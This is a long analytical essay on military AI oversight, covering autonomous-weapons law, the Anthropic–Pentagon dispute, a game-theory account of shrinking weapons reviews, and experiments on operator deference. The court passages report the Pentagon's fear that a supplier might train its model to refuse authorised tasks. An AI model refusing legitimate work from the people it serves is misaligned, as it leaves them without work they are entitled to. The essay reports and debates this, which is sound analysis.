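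A ban might even forbid weapons that would spare civilians. Engineers can now design autonomous weapons to try to avoid civilians, according to Lyngaas's May 2026 CNN report, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. A hypothetical drone might attack only people carrying rifles and turn away if a child comes into view. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would forbid this drone but not the artillery shell that an army might fire instead, which cannot turn away.

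This is a serious objection to a complete ban on targeting people, but it holds only if the drone works. A farmer's tool can look like a rifle, and a soldier trying to surrender may still be holding one. Only extensive tests would show how often the software gets such cases wrong, and armed forces rarely publish test results. The objection is also much weaker against the Red Cross's restrictions on other autonomous weapons, because an army could still use a discriminating weapon against tanks or radars in places without civilians.

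The claim that existing law is enough assumes that somebody applies the law before a weapon goes into use, but most states are not publicly known to do so. A government can truthfully say that the law forbids indiscriminate weapons while fielding one that no lawyer has examined.

A flat ban would leave less to the judgment of army lawyers, but it would still be hard for outsiders to enforce. A software update can switch a drone from remote control to autonomy, and an inspector who finds the wreckage may not be able to tell which mode it was in. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. A state that kept to the ban therefore could not be sure that its enemy did too.

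### What Congress requires

A national legislature can act without waiting for Russia or Israel. In the United States, Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive only "non-statutory" requirements, so it could not waive the senior review of autonomous weapons if Congress wrote that review into law. The deputy secretary could then waive the review only if Congress allowed it.

The present rules are easier to change. Trump has already ordered an update to Directive 3000.09, as AP reported, and a later president could order another.

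American law makes commanders responsible for decisions to kill. Beyond that, it sets no explicit limits on where the armed forces may use AI in the steps that lead to a strike, according to Lyngaas. In its yearly defence authorisation acts, Congress has mostly asked for information:

- Under the act for fiscal year 2024, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days when it changes Directive 3000.09.
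- The act for 2025 requires regular reports, until the end of 2029, on lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys.
- The act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers under the directive.

These duties are statutory, so the board cannot waive them. Through them, some members of Congress should learn when an official excuses a weapon from the senior review, even if the public does not. But the Pentagon can report a waiver and still field the weapon. The duties also follow the directive's scope, which excludes decision-support systems and does not address waivers of an ordinary weapons review.

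A stronger law would be difficult to write. Officials can interpret the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" as they like, so a statute with the same wording would be easy to satisfy, though hard to waive. Congress could instead require a person to approve every target, but that would prohibit a ship's defences from firing automatically at missiles that arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. Lawmakers would need an exception for such defences, and the Pentagon's lawyers would have to decide which weapons fell within it.

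Congress can at least correct its mistakes every year, when it passes a defence authorisation act. The parties to the Geneva convention have just given themselves two years to write a text that may not be binding. But a statute would restrain only the United States, and advocates of speed would object that its rivals had accepted no such limit.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

No treaty or statute forbids fully autonomous weapons, so a contract that allows "any lawful use" gives the Pentagon a great deal of freedom. Anthropic tried to keep two limits of its own.

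American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). At first the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. After 18 months of vetting, it cleared Anthropic for top-secret work, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

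In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for "all lawful uses", and in his January memo Hegseth extended that demand to every AI supplier. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Between December and early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary who also runs the Barrier Removal Board. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with.

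Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from military work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to comply. The threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

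### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth used two different statutes against the company, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early step | Blocked the government's measures on 26 March | Refused on 8 April to suspend the designation |
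| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Main reason | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorised tasks |

Rita Lin, the judge in California, found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and had punished the company without first giving it a chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but not to impose such broad penalties.

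The appeals court was more willing to defer to the Pentagon. In April it declined to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but in September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the designation depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

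Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not cover a supplier that enforces its restrictions openly and honestly, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The September ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since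 2018.

### Whether a supplier should hold a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. Voters have no way to remove the head of a software company, as they can a president who fights a war badly. If every supplier could forbid uses it disliked, the Pentagon would have to fight under several sets of private rules, which could change when a company replaced its chief executive. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

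There is also a practical objection. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses of software the military depends on. For example, a commander under attack could hardly call a supplier to ask for an exception. According to Michael's court declaration, Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of its limits.

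Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operations beyond its usage limits. Michael had also complained that an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. A written limit causes less uncertainty than Michael's example suggests, because planners know about it beforehand and can buy another product for the task it forbids. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to one.

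Anthropic's case is most convincing on reliability, because the company trained Claude and knows more than its customers about how the model fails. Its position resembles that of a crane maker that states a maximum load. A customer who ignores the figure may kill someone, but stating it doesn't give the maker a veto over building sites. The comparison fits only part of the dispute, because Anthropic also said that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and it would object to mass surveillance even if Claude did the work perfectly. A company has no special knowledge of such questions that would entitle it to overrule an elected government, though it can still decline to sell.

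The two courts also emphasised different aspects of Anthropic's power over Claude. The appeals court's majority relied on the restrictions that, by Anthropic's own account, it builds into the model. Judge Lin relied on undisputed evidence that, after delivery, Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model, shut it down or enforce its usage limits by technical means. These findings are compatible, because a company may have no control over a model it has already delivered and still be able to train the next one to refuse certain tasks.

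Testing is the obvious protection against that. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operations. Each new model completely replaces the old one, so testers at least know when they have a new version to examine. However, Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers in July called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque". If testers cannot discover that a supplier has trained a model to refuse orders, they may also miss a model's tendency to mistake civilians for soldiers. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so the problem extends to suppliers that accepted every lawful use of their models.

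A supplier's terms are a weak limit on the military. They apply only to that supplier's product, and eight companies have agreed to "lawful operational use" of theirs. Anthropic's terms also put few limits on decision support. According to Lyngaas, people familiar with American operations said Claude had helped flag possible targets in the war with Iran. Hegseth told the Senate that people made the final decisions. If so, that use was not lethal autonomous warfare.

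The dispute may have a larger effect on what suppliers disclose. Reviewers need companies to tell them where a model is unreliable. Anthropic did so, and the Pentagon then excluded it. In its petition for rehearing, the company argues that the September ruling could extend a law against hostile foreign actors to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, and a company can still report a fault without forbidding a use. But a supplier whose engineers doubt a model is ready for some military task now has a commercial reason to keep those doubts out of the contract, and perhaps out of the documents it gives testers.

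## Whether competition forces review to shrink

Hegseth and treaty campaigners disagree about most things, but both assume that competition pushes states to cut their reviews. Critics who call the current system slow assume that delay does serious damage in war. Supporters of continuous review assume that an army will keep funding thorough tests while its rivals hurry.

Whether they are right depends on how much a state gains by shortening review, and how much it loses through the failures that follow.

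### A game between two states

A simple game makes the argument easier to check, though its numbers are only illustrative. Two rival states each choose full or shortened review. If only one shortens review, it fields its weapons sooner and gains an advantage of s, while its rival loses s. Any state that shortens review also loses c through accidents and weapons that don't work. If both shorten, the advantages cancel out and each state loses c.

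| What the states choose | Scores when s = 3 and c = 1 | Scores when s = 1 and c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep full review | 0 each | 0 each |
| A shortens, B does not | A gets 2, B gets −3 | A gets −2, B gets −1 |
| Both shorten | −1 each | −3 each |

When s is 3 and c is 1, each state does better by shortening its review, whatever the other does. If its rival keeps full review, shortening raises its score from 0 to 2. If its rival shortens, doing the same raises its score from −3 to −1. So both shorten and end at −1, although both would have scored 0 by keeping full review. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty would help both states if each could check that the other was obeying it, but states keep most of their weapons reviews secret.

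When s is 1 and c is 3, shortening review lowers a state's score from 0 to −2 if its rival keeps full review, and from −1 to −3 if its rival shortens too. The state should therefore keep full review either way, even without a treaty. In general, shortening raises a state's score whenever s is greater than c.

Now suppose that in this second case 2.5 of the 3 points of damage fall on civilians in the country where the war takes place, and that neither government counts those 2.5 points. Each government weighs a gain of 1 against a loss of 0.5 and shortens its reviews. By their own reckoning both end at −0.5, but each has caused 3 points of damage. In this example the damage outweighs the gain from speed, and governments choose speed only because most of the damage falls on other people.

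A government can also overestimate its rival's speed. Wrongly believing that the rival has already shortened its reviews does no harm in this game, because the best choice is the same either way, but overestimating s can lead to a loss. If s is really 1 and c is 3, but a frightened government thinks s is 4, it will shorten its reviews alone, expecting to gain one point, and will lose two.

Beliefs about the rival matter more if falling behind hurts more than getting ahead helps. Suppose a state gains 1 point if only it shortens review and loses 3 if only its rival does, and any state that shortens review also loses 2 points for doing so. If both states keep full review, neither wants to change, because shortening review alone would score −1. But a state that expects its rival to shorten review will do the same, because it would then score −2 instead of −3. A false rumour could therefore lead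 both to cut their reviews, and each would see the other's cuts as proof that it had been right. Political scientists call this a security dilemma.

Governments do misjudge how far ahead a rival is. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful and that the United States was ahead.

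### What an army gains by moving faster

The best evidence for a large s comes from Ukraine. American-made Excalibur shells, which find their targets by satellite navigation, lost most of their accuracy within months, once Russian forces learnt to jam the signal. McKee and Colclough, in their Lieber Institute post, warn that both sides in Ukraine are moving towards autonomous weapons, but they do not measure how long either side takes to answer the other's innovations. They base their estimate that an update may be needed in hours on the tanks with tyres, not on a record of Ukrainian or Russian updates.

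Even measuring the cycle would not be enough to determine s, which also depends on how much of the cycle review takes up. Suppose the tank-finding weapon works for 30 days before the enemy invents a new disguise. Engineers then take five days to retrain it, and lawyers and testers take ten days to review the new version. The weapon works for 30 days in every 45, or 67 per cent of the time. Without review it would work 86 per cent of the time, a large gain for an army under attack. But if the enemy needs 180 days to find a new disguise, abolishing review raises the figure only from 92 to 97 per cent.

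With a one-day check, of the kind that supporters of continuous review propose for most updates, the weapon would work 83 per cent of the time in the 30-day case. The army would still get most of the benefit of having no review.

Ukraine is therefore a poor guide to the rivalry between the United States and China. Their armies are not fighting each other, so neither can disguise its tanks in response to the other's drone attacks last week. Advocates of speed can reply that a war might start suddenly, and that an army can't wait until the fighting starts to learn how to update its weapons within days. This is a good reason to build and practise a fast procedure in peacetime, but a weaker reason to skip checks then, when there is usually time for them.

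American officials have long cited China as a reason to hurry. In 2023 the Biden administration launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles by 2026 to keep pace with China (Bajak, 2023, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*). At the time, neither China nor Russia had signed the American-led declaration on responsible military AI.

Much less is known about how China checks its weapons. It is a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds it, but it publishes very little about its reviews. The Chinese army displayed uncrewed aircraft and undersea drones at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, but the display did not show how well they work, how long they were tested or whether lawyers had reviewed them. Any claim about whether China gains speed by skipping review is therefore a guess.

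### What failures cost the army itself

Armies have their own reasons to want careful review. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Soldiers also die when their weapons fail to fire. Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed tests, according to a letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The Senate passed the measure 91 to 5.

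Commanders may also see civilian protection as part of fighting well. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* reported that Hegseth polled them in early 2025 about the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme, whose staff study who lives and works near possible targets. He offered them a 65 per cent cut in staff, a small office in Washington, or abolition. Nine commanders chose the staff cut, the mildest option, and two rejected all three.

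Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Hegseth that cuts would bring an "increased risk of target misidentification". Its leaders wrote that the programme had made their forces more precise and therefore more lethal. Their claims deserve some caution because they were defending their own staff. But they would also have to fight with whatever remained after the cuts, and they would be unlikely to defend staff who only hindered operations.

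This interest in accuracy protects civilians from only some errors. If software mistakes a school for a headquarters, the army wastes a bomb and leaves the real headquarters standing, so it has a military reason to correct the fault. If the software correctly identifies a headquarters but underestimates how many families live next door, the attack still succeeds. Commanders may care about those families on moral grounds, and analysts told ProPublica that civilian deaths help insurgents recruit. These harms take longer to appear and are harder to count than a wasted bomb, so a government in a hurry is more likely to leave them out of c.

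### Where the time goes

No publicly known official audit or programme history separates the time spent on legal review from the time spent on contracting, security authorisation, testing and production. Without such figures, nobody can say how much faster the Pentagon would field AI if legal review were shortened or eliminated.

Security authorisation is the best-documented delay. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) found that it routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services studied. But Hegseth wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of release. An Army system authorised for an office network needs another assessment before soldiers can use it in the field.

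Courtney, a Navy officer, also describes duplicated testing. Each service decides what evidence is enough to trust an AI system. If the Air Force approves software that predicts faults in aircraft engines and the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers are not required to read the Air Force's results. They may also have to relabel their own data before testing the software, because the services store and describe data differently.

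Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons have a ten-day limit. If a review took all ten days and started only after a three-month security authorisation, abolishing it would cut the total from about 100 days to 90. With a six-month authorisation, the total would fall from about 190 days to 180. If the legal review and the authorisation ran at the same time, abolishing the review would save nothing. The proportion saved would be larger for an update to software that was already authorised, such as the retrained tank-finder.

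Some delay comes from involving testers too late. In December 2025 Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), made 13 recommendations on testing, including that the Pentagon bring testers into programmes early and test repeatedly as a design develops. GAO reported that the Pentagon fully accepted seven of them. According to the letter that Warren's office published, the Pentagon had carried out none by August 2026.

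The game's choice between full and shortened review combines several separate choices. The Pentagon could gain speed while keeping c small by sharing authorisations and test results between services. But c could be very large if it drops the only test that would have found a fault. A government under real competitive pressure ought to start with the changes that keep c small.

It is also hard to tell how much protection would be lost by cutting each kind of review. Testing has stopped at least one major weapon, the Sergeant York, which Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled in 1985 after it did badly in operational tests. There is no public case of lawyers stopping or altering an AI weapon, which fits what the campaign group Article 36 found in 2016 about weapons in general. Secrecy may hide some cases, and engineers may drop a design before a lawyer has to reject it. But a sceptic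 could fairly say that if reviews almost never change anything, they may take little time and prevent little harm.

### Fewer testers, lawyers and civilian-harm staff

Since 2025 Hegseth has greatly reduced two of the bodies that check American weapons and attacks. The test office's figures come from GAO, as reported in Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Officials gave ProPublica most of the civilian-harm figures anonymously. The training centre's count comes from The Intercept, as cited in The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*.

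| Body | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Operational test office, authorised civilian posts | 126, of which 106 had someone in them | 30 |
| Weapons programmes on the test office's oversight list | 265 in fiscal year 2024 | 173 in fiscal year 2025 |
| Civilian-harm programme, all commands | Just under 200 people | About two dozen |
| Civilian-harm staff at Central Command | 16 | 1 |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains staff and collects data | 40 | 9 |

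The test office had recovered to 45 posts by September 2025, according to Military Times. Its remaining staff told auditors that they had more programmes to watch, some in unfamiliar fields such as electronic warfare. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

Some of the programmes that left the oversight list had finished their tests, and the Pentagon had merged or cancelled others, so these did not lose a check they needed. GAO found that the cuts raised the risk of faulty weapons reaching soldiers, particularly through a fast route for buying weapons called the middle tier of acquisition, but it did not find a case where this had happened. In February 2026 the oversight office covered only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier projects, and its staff feared that the services would use the route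 to avoid legally required tests.

The cuts matter especially for AI because this office wrote the Pentagon's manual on testing AI-enabled systems. According to Courtney, the manual requires government testers to use data that the contractor did not train the model on. Checking whether the services do this takes people who understand both the weapon and the model.

Outsiders will also find it harder to judge the results, because by the end of July the Pentagon had removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. Officials said enemies could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from them, according to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة.. مخاوف من إخفاء العيوب؟*, citing the American magazine Responsible Statecraft. The danger may be real, but Congress requires an unclassified report every year.

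The evidence about military lawyers is less clear. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the most senior lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and Congress later moved to make the defense secretary explain any such removal, according to Defense One's *Pentagon would have to explain future JAG firings under NDAA provision* (2025). Brigadier General Eric Widmar, legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, has since announced that he will retire almost a year early. Rutledge's *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected* reports that he gave family reasons, so his departure is weak evidence of pressure on lawyers.

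Hegseth also authorised up to 600 military lawyers to work as temporary immigration judges, with 150 in the first group, according to another letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. Defense One's *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs* (2026) reported that dozens went, while Novelly's *Congress wants answers on Pentagon’s use of military lawyers in civilian jobs* (2026) put the number at about 600. Neither figure shows how many had reviewed weapons. The Senate has proposed that GAO study the effect on the legal corps and report by 16 April 2027, according to Military Times' *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* (2026).

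In March 2026 Hegseth ordered each service to divide its legal work again. The services had 45 days to report and another six months to make the changes, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). Uniformed lawyers are to concentrate on fighting, military justice and the law of armed conflict, while civilian lawyers take work such as purchasing, according to Federal News Network's *DoD launches review of legal offices* (2026). A weapons review applies the law of armed conflict to a purchase, so it could fall to either group. If the services give it to civilians who have never advised a commander, the reviewers will know less about how soldiers will use the weapon. But if the change frees uniformed lawyers from contract disputes, they might have more time for reviews.

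The civilian-harm programme may partly recover. In April the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed restoring it to 70 full-time staff, about 35 per cent of its former size. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Bowman, 2026) reports that the programme originally had more than 150 staff and that Hegseth had not signed the plan by the end of August.

*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon scrapped a database of records on civilian harm and built an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. A defence official claimed that the Maven Smart System now gave civilians better protection, The New Republic reported. That could be true, because software can search more records than a person can. Someone would have to test the software to find out, and the Pentagon has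 fewer independent testers than before.

### Rivalry and the other explanations

Competition explains some of this. In a November 2025 speech, Military Times reported, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In the terms of the game, he was betting that s is larger than c. He also justified the cuts to the test office partly by the need to get weapons to soldiers quickly. The pressure for speed did not begin with him, since the Biden administration gave China as its reason for Replicator.

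But the Biden administration faced the same rivals and made different choices about review. It set up the civilian-harm programme in 2022. In 2023, the year it launched Replicator, it reissued Directive 3000.09 and kept the senior review of autonomous weapons. The comparison is imperfect because AI has improved a great deal since then, and Hegseth could argue that the race has become more urgent. Still, such different choices are hard to explain if competition with China forces a government to cut review.

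In September 2026 a group of countries, including American allies, met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in war. Allam and Rose (2026), in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*, reported that the United States had helped found the group but sent no delegation. European members of NATO are much nearer to the Russian army than Washington is, and they have as much reason to fear falling behind. However, attending a meeting takes little effort and does not prove that they review weapons thoroughly.

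Ideology explains the cuts to the civilian-harm programme better than rivalry does. Officials told ProPublica that Hegseth considered the work "woke" and expected commanders to agree with him. He had long complained that lawyers and restrictive rules held soldiers back. The commanders who might have to fight Russia, China or Iran objected to the cuts, but if competition had forced the cuts, those commanders should have asked for them. The Army's civilian leadership did support abolishing the programme, but on the ground that it was redundant.

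Budget pressure explains less of the cuts to review than it seems to, because the savings are small. The Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 civilian posts in 2025, or roughly 10 per cent (Noury 2026, *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*). Hegseth cut the test office's posts by 76 per cent, far more than the average. He expected this to save $300 million a year, and the Pentagon still cites those savings to defend the cuts (Terrill 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). That is less than 0.05 per cent of the defence budget, and one faulty weapons programme can waste several times as much. The civilian-harm programme had cost even less, about $80 million a year.

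The arms industry also has a motive to weaken the test office, whose reports have often embarrassed manufacturers. According to the account Lebanon24 relays, members of Congress had earlier tried to abolish the office, and the Biden administration tried to restrict its reports before giving way to public pressure. Industry influence is plausible because these attempts predate Hegseth. But no public evidence shows that companies chose which programmes left the oversight list. The members of Congress who wrote to Hegseth in August asked him whether any had.

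The two-state game also assumes that a government works out s and c before it decides, but there is little sign that the Pentagon did. Federal law requires it to analyse the effects of reducing its civilian workforce, but GAO found that the Pentagon had no plan to review the effects of the 2025 cuts. The members of Congress wrote that, as of May 2026, the Pentagon had neither justified reorganising the test office nor provided the analysis of its effects that Congress had ordered.

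Sceptics of the arms-race account are therefore right that competition did not force these cuts. It did give Hegseth a reason to want speed, and it makes the cuts harder for his critics to reverse, because restoring any review can look like helping China. A treaty would help where states face a prisoner's dilemma, as two warring armies that update their weapons every few weeks might. It would not have saved the 15 posts at Central Command, because Hegseth eliminated them against the advice of the commanders who had to fight.

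## Whether operators defer to AI recommendations: the experiments

When a government cuts its testers, lawyers and civilian-harm staff, more depends on the analyst who accepts or rejects each of the software's recommendations. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026), who teaches law at the University of Haifa, writes that many legal scholars assume people will defer to the machine until human judgement is little more than a rubber stamp. Shereshevsky thinks scholars have repeated this assumption so often that it may become conventional wisdom before anyone knows whether it is true. A few researchers have tested it on soldiers, cadets and civilians. Some found too much trust in the machine, some too little, and some found that the machine made no difference.

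### Counting both kinds of error

Accepting a recommendation does harm only if the recommendation is wrong. To find out whether people defer too much, an experimenter has to separately measure the share of wrong recommendations people accept and the share of right ones they reject.

Suppose targeting software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. A hurried analyst approves 95 per cent of them, whether or not they are right. A careful analyst rejects half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones, and so approves 860. The table also includes a third analyst, who approves 860 at random.

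| | Hurried analyst | Careful analyst | Random analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations approved, out of 900 | 855 | 810 | 774 |
| Wrong recommendations approved, out of 100 | 95 | 50 | 86 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 10% | 5.8% | 10% |

The hurried analyst's approvals are wrong exactly as often as the software's recommendations, so the human check doesn't improve accuracy. The careful analyst approves 45 fewer wrong targets than the hurried one, but also 45 fewer right ones. That is a good exchange if the wrong targets are family homes, because an army can look again at a target it rejected by mistake but can't undo a strike. It may be a bad one for a base under missile attack.

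The careful and random analysts approve the same number of targets, but the random analyst wrongly approves 36 more. So a commander who knows only an analyst's approval count cannot tell whether the analyst is any good.

More accurate software also makes careful analysts look worse. If 990 of the 1,000 recommendations are right, a careful analyst with the same habits catches five of the ten errors and rejects 99 correct recommendations, so about 95 per cent of the analyst's objections are mistaken. A commander might conclude that the objections are a nuisance, and the analyst might stop making them.

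People also accept bad advice from colleagues, so to show that the machine is the problem, a researcher has to compare its advice with the same advice from a person, or with no advice.

### Cadets, civilians and enemy aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports how 236 West Point cadets responded to right and wrong advice in an aircraft-identification test. Horowitz and Kahn first ran the test in 2022 on 9,000 adults in nine countries, and published the results in 2024. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 of those adults who had attended university and were no older than 25.

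Participants had ten or seven seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. Then an algorithm or a human analyst usually offered an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. Everyone did five practice rounds with feedback, then five easier test rounds, in which the picture showed enough to work out the answer, and five harder ones. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

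When the algorithm gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Kahn and colleagues also give figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, which are lower because they divide the errors by all rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong.

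Even the higher figures may understate the problem, because the calculation seems to include rounds in which a person had already chosen the wrong answer and so could not switch to it. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52 per cent, barely better than chance. If each group did equally well in the easier test rounds, cadets gave up about 11 per cent of their right answers when the algorithm disagreed, and civilians about 35 per cent.

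Still, the civilians had good reason to defer, since they were guessing and had no way of knowing that the advice was wrong about half the time.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice, and they classify about 45 per cent of rounds in each group as algorithm aversion. This figure is doubtful because their total seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with a person's right answer and the person kept it. They write that they looked at rounds in which the algorithm contradicted a person's first answer, and they count 1,592 for the civilians. But 702 civilians played five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, which would produce only about 1,560 rounds with AI advice of any kind. The experiment is therefore better evidence about automation bias than about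 algorithm aversion.

A similar difficulty affects the figures for how often people changed their answers after any advice. The summary tables give 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians, but the discussion gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference. With either set of figures, cadets changed their answers between half and two-thirds as often as civilians.

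Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested than when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. It would be if the description reflected the adviser's accuracy, but the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions. Soldiers who hear that a system has passed its review may also trust it more, which is justified only if the review was sound. If the Pentagon approves a system after very little testing, operators could be less careful with it than with one they knew was untested.

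### Whether training explains the cadets' results

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and lessons about AI helped the cadets, but say they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, so the cadets may have been better at such tasks before they arrived. The cadets were mostly men, while the civilians were mostly women from several countries. The cadets also took the test in May 2025, three years after the civilians, and many more people had used AI by then. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed the test, for a tiny amount of course credit.

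The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and were more sceptical of it. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the reverse was true of the civilians. But once the researchers had allowed for other differences, neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. This counts against the idea that AI lessons explain the two groups' different results, although general military training still might.

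In the 2022 survey, people with the least experience and knowledge of AI were the most inclined to reject its advice, those with a little were inclined to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with more. If soldiers follow this pattern, a half-day introduction to AI could lead sceptics to trust it without teaching them when to doubt it. The survey is weaker evidence about experts, since only 25 of its 9,000 participants answered both of its factual questions about AI correctly.

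### Strikes that would kill civilians

Identifying an aircraft by its wings has a right answer, but deciding whether to bomb a building also requires judging whether the intelligence is good enough to justify the likely civilian deaths. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, covers decisions of this kind. The researchers built a replica of a military targeting decision-support system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when the expected harm to civilians was high.

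Shereshevsky describes what is evidently the same study, which he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the three set out to learn whether decision-makers would defer more to AI because it seemed objective, or less because they doubted it and did not know who would answer for its mistakes. Shereshevsky writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, and that the experiments produced no evidence of automation bias.

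This is the best evidence against the rubber-stamp assumption. The sample is large, the participants belong to armed forces that use such software, and the decision resembles a real one much more closely than the aircraft puzzle does. If military personnel automatically trusted machines more than people, the difference should have been in the opposite direction.

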